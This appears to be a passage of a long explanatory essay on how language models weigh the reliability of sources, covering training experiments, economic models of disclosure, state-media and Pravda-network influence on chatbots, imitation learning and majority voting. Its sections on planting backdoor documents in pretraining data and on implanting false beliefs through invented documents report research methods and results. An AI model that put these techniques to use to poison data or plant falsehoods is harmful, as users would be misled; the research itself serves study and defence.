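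This is surprising because ignoring the bad source did not reduce the loss in the second stage. The researchers partly explain it by suggesting that the first stage changes the effect of each later adjustment. Learning a statement from the good source also moves the model's answers to related questions toward agreement with that statement, while learning one from the bad source does so less. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the network has learned something about how to learn without a procedure designed to teach it that.

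The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. One exception was that, on direct questions about who an alias referred to, the model did better with statements from a third source it had never encountered than with statements from the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this.

A source's good record could also outweigh direct evidence. When the good source was right 95 per cent of the time and the bad source was wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones, even though the training data contained answers that contradicted those false statements and supported the true ones.

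### Style as a cue

Most documents have a recognisable style but no record of accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts written in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. Neither version was true, so a model with no preference between the styles would favour each half the time.

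| Styles in conflict | How often the model favoured the first (%) |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7 |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3 |

The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching their style. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

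Formal text is probably more accurate on average, so formality is a useful cue. But Li and colleagues found that the model's preference for newspapers over novels depends on how often other documents agree with each. They invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral biographies that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to favour the better-supported group, even on people who had no supporting documents. In another test, they added documents that agreed with the novels and the newspapers equally often, and the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten supporting documents agreed with the novels, the preference reversed.

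### Sources in the prompt

More recent work has mostly tested how trained models treat sources named in a prompt. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a news outlet had given a different number, and asked again. A more reliable outlet should change a model's answer more, but with the question and the size of the error held constant, it did so only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The outlet's popularity affected the answers slightly more than its reliability, but both effects were small.

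Larger and newer models were better at resisting false numbers but no better at distinguishing between outlets. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

The models had learned something about the outlets. When the researchers asked them to rate an outlet before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a combined score from several independent rating systems. This prompt also made the models' changes of answer depend more on reliability, but those changes still had a correlation of only 0.09 with the independent score. Part of the difficulty is therefore that models don't use what they have learned about a source.

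Models respond unevenly to explicit descriptions of a source's reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a misleading suggestion 1.3 per cent of the time when the prompt described its source as right 20 per cent of the time, and 58.6 per cent when the stated figure was 90 per cent. Qwen3-32B hardly distinguished between the two. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said that its source was never right, so the suggestion was useful only for ruling that answer out.

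Instructions to ignore a source don't reliably work either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to base a summary on the reliable one. When Reddit was the unreliable source, it influenced between 61 and 87 per cent of the summaries by OpenAI's o3, depending on which reliable source it was paired with.

It is not clear where models' preferences among real outlets come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often news outlets' names appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" in several large corpora. The counts did not match the models' rankings of the outlets. This result does not support the simplest explanation, that models favour outlets whose standards people often write about, though the counts are a crude measure of reputation and the models' actual training data was not available.

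### Agreement without truth

All these ways of learning about sources share a weakness, which a small change to the model of Ravfogel and colleagues shows. Suppose the untruthful authors all give the same false answer about each subject instead of answering at random. If truthful and untruthful authors each write half of the passages, a predictor first gives each group's answer a probability of 0.5. After one statement from either group, it can give that group's next answer a probability of 1, which reduces the loss by 0.69.

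Learning which group is writing helps the predictor equally whether that group is truthful or not, and its activations may form two distinct clusters. But as with the three sources whose accuracies nobody knew, the text does not determine which cluster corresponds to the truthful group. If the untruthful group writes 60 per cent of the passages, the more frequent answer is the false one.

The experiments on personas and reputation can't rule out that models learn to trust sources for being consistent rather than true. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so their network learned to recognise two consistent groups. Li and colleagues' invented people had no true biographies, so only agreement could make a newspaper seem reliable. In the experiment with aliases, the model learned to trust a source that matched the questions and answers in its training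 data. If those answers had been false, it would have learned to trust the source that repeated them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

In a real corpus, the truth has another advantage besides the tendency of some errors to scatter, because later text records how some claims turned out. An astronomer and an astrologer may both predict events for next year, and that year's news will match the astronomer's predictions better. A predictor could learn from this to favour astronomers over astrologers on other questions.

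That step assumes that a source that is reliable on one subject is reliable on others, which is often false. An astronomer who is right about eclipses may be wrong about nutrition. Ashkinaze and colleagues make a similar point about drugs.com, which is more credible on drugs than on films. On questions that no later text settles, a model can rely only on this kind of extrapolation and on the agreement of other writers.

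### Labelling documents with their source

Developers usually strip out much of the information about where a document came from before training on it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) restored some of it by placing the website's domain name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The model had to predict only the text after the name. For the last 10 per cent, they left the domain names out so that the model would also work without them.

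Averaged over ten tests, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as one trained normally on 240 billion. Putting the address of a trivia website before common-sense questions raised the first model's score from 54.7 to 60.9 per cent, while the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. The labels had taught the model something about how different websites write. On TruthfulQA, the method raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training on more unlabelled text raised it to 37.8.

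Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, and the average score did not change. The labels helped by showing which documents belonged together, not by identifying one group as Wikipedia and another as a forum. Labels like these help a network sort writers into groups, which it can already do from the text alone, but they don't show which group is right.

The quality ratings in these studies don't measure truth, so they don't supply the missing information. For example, a well-written textbook with an outdated theory could get a high educational score. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that educational scores did not speed up training, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they made fine enough distinctions.

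Source labels may also have a drawback, because a model that always receives the label has less need to work out the source from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short, unlabelled prompt, which is the kind people often give chatbots. They caught up when the prompt was longer.

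### Treating text as evidence

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues have proposed a more radical change: a "Scientist AI" meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), treats the truth of a statement as a hidden cause that the system has to infer, because we can see what people have stated but not whether it is true.

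*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later develops the proposal in more detail. The first stage of its design converts ordinary text into records of who wrote what, where and when. For example, a blog post would become a record that a certain blogger wrote "Sydney is the capital of Australia" on a certain date, which is accurate even though the blogger is wrong. The design reserves the plain form, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", for direct measurements, completed computations, proved statements and hypotheses whose truth is unknown.

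One possible explanation for a blogger writing "Sydney is the capital" is that the claim is true, and the system must consider it during training. The blogger might instead have confused the largest city with the capital, or been joking. The hypothesis that Sydney is the capital also has to fit what everyone else wrote about Sydney and Canberra. A user can then ask separately what a typical blogger would write and which city is the capital. An ordinary predictor treats both questions as requests to continue a text.

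This addresses a defect of next-token prediction, whose objective contains no term for the facts. It also gives anchors a definite place. Measurements and proofs enter the data as facts, while a scientific consensus enters only as something scientists have written. The system could therefore, in principle, assign a low probability to a claim nearly everybody makes.

Bengio and colleagues state what the conversion stage must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They acknowledge that most subjects outside mathematics and science offer few direct observations, so the system would have to carry its understanding of plain factual statements over from subjects that offer more. They expect this to work because a single fact can explain many people's statements more compactly than a separate explanation for each, but they describe this as a premise that needs testing. A shared misconception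 can also be a compact explanation of what people write, as Krestnikov's single false rule was.

The design still requires assumptions about the reporting process. Suppose that ten writers make the same claim, that each is right 70 per cent of the time, and that the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If all ten checked it independently, the odds that it is true are about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are 7 to 3. The ten records may look the same in both cases, and unless something else in the data reveals the copying, the answer depends on the system's prior assumption about how common copying is.

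## Text written to persuade or conceal

Someone who copies a false claim from an almanac usually believes it, but advertisers, press officers and censors often know the truth. What they publish depends both on the truth and on what they want readers to do. Honest writers may make different mistakes from one another, in which case correct accounts by other writers outnumber each mistake. Writers who share an aim tend to mislead in the same direction, and they have the strongest reason to do so where the truth would hurt them most.

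Writers who want to persuade or conceal leave things out for different reasons than other writers do. An obituary writer leaves out a date of birth because nobody could find it, and few people write that bananas are yellow, since readers already know. A manufacturer may leave out a test result because of what it shows. A reader who knows the manufacturer's motive can then infer something about the result from its omission.

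### When writers can stay silent but not lie

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has data about a product and earns more the more a customer buys. The salesman can conceal any of the data but can't misreport them, perhaps because the law requires truth in advertising. The customer knows this and knows what the salesman wants.

Suppose a laboratory gives every kettle a safety grade from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest, and all grades are equally common. Each manufacturer decides whether to print its grade on its web page. If none did, buyers would expect an average kettle, with a grade of 3, so manufacturers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by printing theirs. Once they do, the unlabelled kettles have grades of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so manufacturers with a 3 gain by printing too. The average then drops to 1.5, and manufacturers with a 2 print theirs as well.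 Only kettles with a grade of 1 remain unlabelled, so buyers can infer that a kettle without a printed grade has a 1.

In Milgrom's general proof, a salesman can always disclose everything, so he conceals data only if the customer will then think at least as highly of the product. But a customer who reasons correctly is right on average. If concealment raised some customers' estimates and lowered none, the estimates would be too high on average, which contradicts this. Concealment therefore gains nothing, and the customer ends up as well informed as if the salesman had disclosed everything.

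The result requires customers to notice that something is missing. As Milgrom points out, his model in effect lets the customer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that half the manufacturers never had their kettles tested and can't prove it. Those with grades of 3 or more still print them, but those with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among the untested. The average grade of an unlabelled kettle is

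(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57,

which is better than admitting to a 2. Five in seven unlabelled kettles are untested and the other two are bad, and buyers can't tell which are which.

A seller can also hide bad news when the customer can take in only so much information. Milgrom shows that a salesman who can report only a few of many results may report the best ones, and that the customer will then assume the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a brochure describes three of a drug's ten trials, a reader who knows there were ten can infer an upper limit on the other seven results but not the results themselves.

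A perfect predictor of the kettle pages in the first example would learn that a fifth of them show no grade. The pages would look the same if a fifth of kettles had never been tested, the law made manufacturers print the grades of the rest, no kettle deserved a 1, and the grades from 2 to 5 were equally common. Unlabelled kettles would then average 3.5 instead of 1. We therefore cannot infer their safety from the pages without an assumption about why manufacturers leave grades out.

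Other text can replace that assumption, but only if someone, such as a customer, has written about kettles catching fire. A predictor then lowers its loss by linking missing grades to fires, without needing a theory of salesmanship. It might even extend the pattern to toasters.

### When writers can lie

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and can send any message, true or not. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the message reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

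For example, a critic knows the quality of every restaurant in town on a scale from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. Readers want to know the true quality, but the critic has friends in the trade and wants readers to think each restaurant is 10 points better than it is. If readers believed the published scores, the critic would add 10 to each. Readers who realised this would subtract 10, so the critic would add 20, and this would continue on any scale meant to let readers work out the exact quality.

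A biased critic can still inform readers with a vocabulary of two words. Suppose the critic writes "poor" for restaurants below 30 on a 100-point scale and "good" for the rest. Readers take "poor" to mean about 15 and "good" to mean about 65, the middle of each range. For a restaurant of quality 30, the critic would like readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so the critic is indifferent between the words. For anything worse, the critic writes "poor" because it leads readers to an estimate closer to the one the critic wants.

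Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the boundaries for an example of this kind, in which each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 10 points, the ranges are 30 and 70 points wide. With a bias of 2 points, there can be five ranges, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. The highest range is the widest, so the critic's praise is less informative than complaints. With a bias of 25 points or more, reviews convey nothing. A salesman who can lie and always wants to sell more also conveys nothing, because he would use the most effective pitch for every product.

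A perfect predictor of the reviews would learn that 70 per cent of restaurants get the word "good". It could not learn where one of these restaurants lies between 30 and 100, because this has no effect on what the critic writes. The critic may call one restaurant "superb" and another "delightful", but the choice of word doesn't depend on the food. Independent inspections of a few restaurants would show what "good" means but would not help to rank the other restaurants the critic calls good. An anchor can settle how to interpret a text, as it did for the three sources of unknown accuracy, but it can't restore detail the writer left out.

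Both models assume that readers reason perfectly and know the writer's motive. Writers can conceal and exaggerate more when their readers are more trusting. A predictor trained on these writers' text learns how they write, even if it has no information about their motives.

### State media and the language of the question

A government that controls the press can suppress criticism and arrange for praise. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2026) investigates whether this affects language models, including those that American companies train.

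Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for five-word sequences that also appeared in news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection, which was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

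Waight and colleagues tested whether companies filter out such text before training by giving commercial models the first half of phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them, at least as high a rate as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the phrases, though not necessarily on the original articles, because other websites repeat them.

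Waight and colleagues tested whether this text could change a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an openly available model, on state-coordinated news. After training on only 6,400 documents, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. In an example from the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the original model was asked whether China is an autocracy and answered that it is, while the model with the extra training answered that China is a democracy.

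According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), the state-scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, so more training in Chinese does not fully explain the change. The researchers warn that recently added documents have an unusually large influence on a model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in ordinary pretraining, where the articles would be mixed with other text.

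If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In a blind comparison, nine people judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked chatbots, and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

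They then extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, measuring media freedom with the World Press Freedom Index (Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). Models tended to give more favourable answers about those in power when asked in the local language of a country with a less free press, but the language made little difference where the press was free.

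The commercial models in these studies are now obsolete, but Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. All of them still gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, although DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were very favourable in both.

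A correlation across countries can't establish the cause by itself. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and critics of their governments may live abroad and write in English. The Chinese experiment makes the causal explanation much more plausible because the researchers changed the training text themselves. But all these tests measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it is true, and English-language writing about foreign governments has its own slants.

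Next-token prediction should make a model's answer depend on the language of the question, because the language is a clue to who would have written the answer and under what constraints. The model may well have learned both the official account and its critics' account. Asking again in another language could therefore produce the other account, but only if people were free to write about the subject in that language.

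Labelling documents with their source would help only partly here. Brandon Stewart, another of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA that the same official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A label that gives only the website would make a repost look like an independent page. The model's answer shows no source, which Stewart describes as separating "the message from the messenger".

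The researchers wrote in Good Authority that they had no evidence that governments had tried to influence language models in this way. The models had learned from propaganda meant for people.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

Investigators suspect one Russian operation of publishing articles to get them into language models' training data. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, whose roughly 150 websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Some researchers call such attempts to influence chatbots "LLM grooming".

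In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors disinformation, reported an audit of ten leading chatbots. According to Lawfare, the audit tested them on false claims circulated by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33 per cent of the time, and Nukta reports that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives, from Manchester and Bern. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to websites linked to Kremlin disinformation. They attribute such references to data voids, subjects on which little credible information exists. If the only pages about an invented scandal belong to the Pravda network, a chatbot that searches for the scandal will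 find those pages.

The two rates measure different things. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of these may have been so obscure that nobody else had written about them. Its rate therefore measures how chatbots handle this network's falsehoods, not how often an ordinary user will receive one. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes its own analysis as small-scale, and its thirteen prompts can't cover many obscure claims.

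Neither audit isolates what the models learned in training. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that all four chatbots they tested could search the web, and that each chatbot's software determined whether it did. An answer that cites a Pravda article may therefore come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved. The source affects the remedy, because a company can quickly block a website from search results but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model.

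Data voids and deliberate manipulation are also compatible explanations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids because searches there return few legitimate sources. A propagandist who invents an event creates a void, since honest journalists had no reason to write about it. Alyukov and colleagues have good evidence that the network does not distort chatbots' answers in general, but weaker evidence that nobody is exploiting data voids.

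Data voids can close once people notice the falsehood. In an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the writer tested ChatGPT and Copilot on two of NewsGuard's claims, that fighters of Ukraine's Azov brigade had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The test was quick and informal, but the result fits the data-void explanation, because credible pages about the claims existed by then.

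For a predictor, a subject with little written about it is worse than a popular misconception, because the corpus may contain no correction. An ideal predictor will then continue a neutral sentence about the subject with the propagandist's falsehood. The propagandist only has to supply most of the text on that subject, which may be a few dozen pages in a corpus of billions.

### A small number of planted documents

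A larger corpus does not always dilute malicious text enough to make it harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They planted documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly the same, so an attacker had to control a much smaller share of the largest corpus, which was over 40 times the size of the smallest.

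This result does not show that the same number of documents could convince a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A backdoor concerns circumstances that ordinary text seldom covers, so the planted documents probably have little to compete with, but a false claim about a capital has to compete with all the text that implies otherwise. Measuring the effect of that contrary text requires a different experiment.

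### Implanting a false belief

Rowan Wang and colleagues described a suitable technique in April 2025. Researchers choose a false claim, write an account of a world in which it is true, and have a language model generate thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, papers and textbook passages. They then train a second model on the documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues improved the technique and tested how deeply the second model believed the claims.

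They measure belief by whether the model uses the claim in tasks where it matters only indirectly, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. Their main experiments implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant. For each claim, the model trained on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

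One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. To test whether models would apply the claim in related tasks, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Models trained on the documents usually applied the implanted claims in such tasks. Putting a persuasive account of the claim in the prompt, without any training, worked about as well.

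The difference emerged when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had only received a prompt often gave up the claim, while trained models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, kept its implanted beliefs even when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it noted that 350 °F was common advice and still settled on 450 °F.

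*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two approaches. The researchers trained a model on invented documents with the relevant claims placed in the prompt, so that it might later treat a new claim in the prompt as if it had trained on that claim. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the model still abandoned the belief after repeated objections.

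How well a falsehood could be implanted depended on what the model had already learned. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims into four groups and also trained a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of training on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and the probe never detected it |
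| A plausible event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the probe missed three claims out of five |
| A technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but the probe usually detected it |
| A blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge, and the probe usually detected it |

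The probe results come from a smaller model that had received 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe detected. The invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that difference.

After training on the false claim about gravity, the model was inconsistent. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. Training had changed some of the model's behaviour without displacing what it had learned before. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success between claims on most measures.

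This is some of the best evidence that a corpus can protect a model against a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov's small models had no such protection when the falsehood was as frequent as the truth. The inverse square law is connected to orbits, tides and much else that people write about, whereas very little depends on where Dustin Johnson played golf. But the model had also been trained on many direct statements of the correct law, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the connections.

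Models began to show belief in most claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. They were trained on these documents last and in concentrated form, so the same text scattered through a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens might have much less effect. In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

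Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, did not change the models' belief in a claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. This agrees with the earlier finding that models respond to style, but it gives little support to the hope that the source of a claim affects them. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly than on whether they seemed realistic.

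Models trained only on paraphrases of one account answered direct questions about the claim as well as models trained on varied documents, but they applied it much less in indirect tasks. Propaganda that repeats a few official phrases may therefore affect a model's answers about a leader more than its reasoning about related subjects. A campaign that used a language model to write thousands of different documents would not have that limitation. Claims about recent events are the easiest to implant, because a corpus has the least text to contradict them.

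## What imitation can recover from its demonstrators

Most writers are trying to do a task, such as diagnosing a patient or winning a game of chess, rather than spread propaganda. Their skill varies, and their text records how they went about the task. A model that predicts this text can also do their work by writing what they would probably have written next. This is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce demonstrators' behaviour from records of what they did or wrote.

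The simplest kind is behaviour cloning. Leo Gao explains in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that it means collecting demonstrations by human experts and training a model to give their actions as high a probability as possible. Pretraining does the same thing with tokens as the actions, so it has the same optimum. Write z for everything the learner can see and a for an action. The ideal clone's probabilities are

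π(a | z) = p(a | z),

where p(a | z) is how often demonstrators took action a in situations that looked like z to the learner. This formula pools good and bad demonstrators, which can make the clone better than any of them. It also leaves out whatever the demonstrators saw and the learner can't see, which can make the clone much worse.

### Beating every demonstrator

Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time. A perfect clone of these players learns the same probabilities. If it samples, picking moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, it plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, as the players do. If it always picks the most likely move, it plays the best move every time.

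Now suppose that the demonstrators make the same tempting mistake half the time. They still play the best move 40 per cent of the time, and the five remaining moves share the other 10 per cent. Sampling is still right 40 per cent of the time, but always taking the most likely move is wrong every time.

A setting called temperature covers the range between these two ways of choosing. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches one.

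| Temperature | Chance of the best move if mistakes scatter (%) | Chance of the best move if half the moves are one mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 29 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100 | 10 |

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the term "transcendence" for cases where a model outperforms every demonstrator in its training data. They prove that a perfect clone sampling at a temperature of 1 can't do this if all the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, because its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. At a low enough temperature, the clone outperforms them all if choosing only its most likely actions would.

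One experiment trained small transformers on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500. The third played no better than its best demonstrators.

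Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less in the data sets with higher rating caps. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three data sets and leaves out most middlegame positions because they occur only once.

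The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they blunder. The clone becomes stronger by not blundering. Zhang and colleagues say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

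### Demonstrators who know different things

The proof about sampling assumes that everyone writes about everything equally often, but lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60 per cent. If each of them writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, a clone that samples is right

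0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent

of the time, with no change of temperature. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which is what happened in the chess experiments, and from skill generalisation, where the model combines facts that no single demonstrator knew together.

They tested all three with invented experts who wrote about a network of fictional facts. For denoising, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, and the experts made their mistakes independently of one another. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always took the most likely word, but only about 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. For selection, each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts,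 the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way to avoid shared misconceptions, because people who know a subject may write most of the text about it even if most people are wrong. The argument is sound, but the experiment seems a weak test of it because the procedure they describe gives each expert randomly chosen wrong beliefs. Selection also fails when the misinformed write more than the experts, as the Pravda network does about scandals it has invented.

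Generalisation was much harder. On questions that required combining a fact from one expert with a fact from another, the model was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on how often words occur together. When it could write out the intermediate fact first, it was right more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Voting over a model's own answers

Lowering the temperature favours the most likely next token, which doesn't always lead to the most likely final answer to a long problem, because many chains of reasoning can end in the same answer. Developers therefore often sample many solutions and return the most frequent answer, a method known as self-consistency. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting over 50 samples raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from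 63.3 to 77.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems.

However, the votes all come from the same model, so they share its systematic errors. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60 per cent. A majority vote is then right 25 per cent of the time with 11 samples and 2 per cent of the time with 101. Yet at least one of 11 samples is right 99.6 per cent of the time.

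Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this gap in published collections of samples. On school-level word problems, Llama 3 8B produced a correct answer to every problem within 10,000 attempts, but the accuracy of voting levelled off at 87 per cent. On harder problems, a model with 1 billion parameters produced a correct answer within 256 attempts on 88 per cent of problems, while voting levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64 attempts. The correct answer had an outright majority on only 20 per cent of those problems. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but its wrong answers varied enough that the correct one was still the most common.

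Training a model to reason might make its errors less scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the network. On the competition problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model agreed 38 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 51 per cent with it on. Agreement between wrong answers rose on all five tests and at both model sizes. Voting did not become less useful overall, because the reasoning models made far fewer mistakes. But when a reasoning model does get a problem wrong, its wrong answers are more likely to agree, so even unanimous samples do not prove that an answer is correct.

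Giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed confident did not help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

The harm from voting is clearer on difficult science questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered a small model's accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and another's on 65.7 per cent. These figures are shares of questions, not falls in the overall score. If a model gets a question right 30 per cent of the time and voting reduces this to zero, that counts as one loss, and gains on easier questions can offset it in the overall score.

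Replacing the majority's answer with another sample can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that having a second model overrule the vote can improve a weaker model, but its comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone. Closing the gap would take a verifier that can identify the right answer when it appears, which counting the samples can't do.

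### What the doctor saw

All these methods depend on the demonstrators' mistakes. A clone can also fail when the demonstrators make none.

Consider a doctor who looks at X-rays and always writes the correct finding, which is "fracture" in 30 per cent of cases. The corpus contains the reports but not the X-rays, and nothing else in the reports hints at the result. A perfect clone gives "fracture" a probability of 0.3 for every patient. If it samples, it agrees with the X-ray

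0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent

of the time. At a temperature near zero it always writes "no fracture", which is right 70 per cent of the time but misses every broken bone. Reports by a thousand equally good doctors wouldn't help, because there are no errors to average out.

The clone is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text, since 30 per cent of the reports say "fracture". But its own reports sound as sure as the doctor's. Doctors who have seen the X-ray have no reason to express doubt, so the clone has no examples of doubt to imitate.

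Gao gives a neat account of why this happens. Let h stand for the hidden information, here the X-ray. Then

p(a | z) = Σ p(h | z) p(a | z, h).

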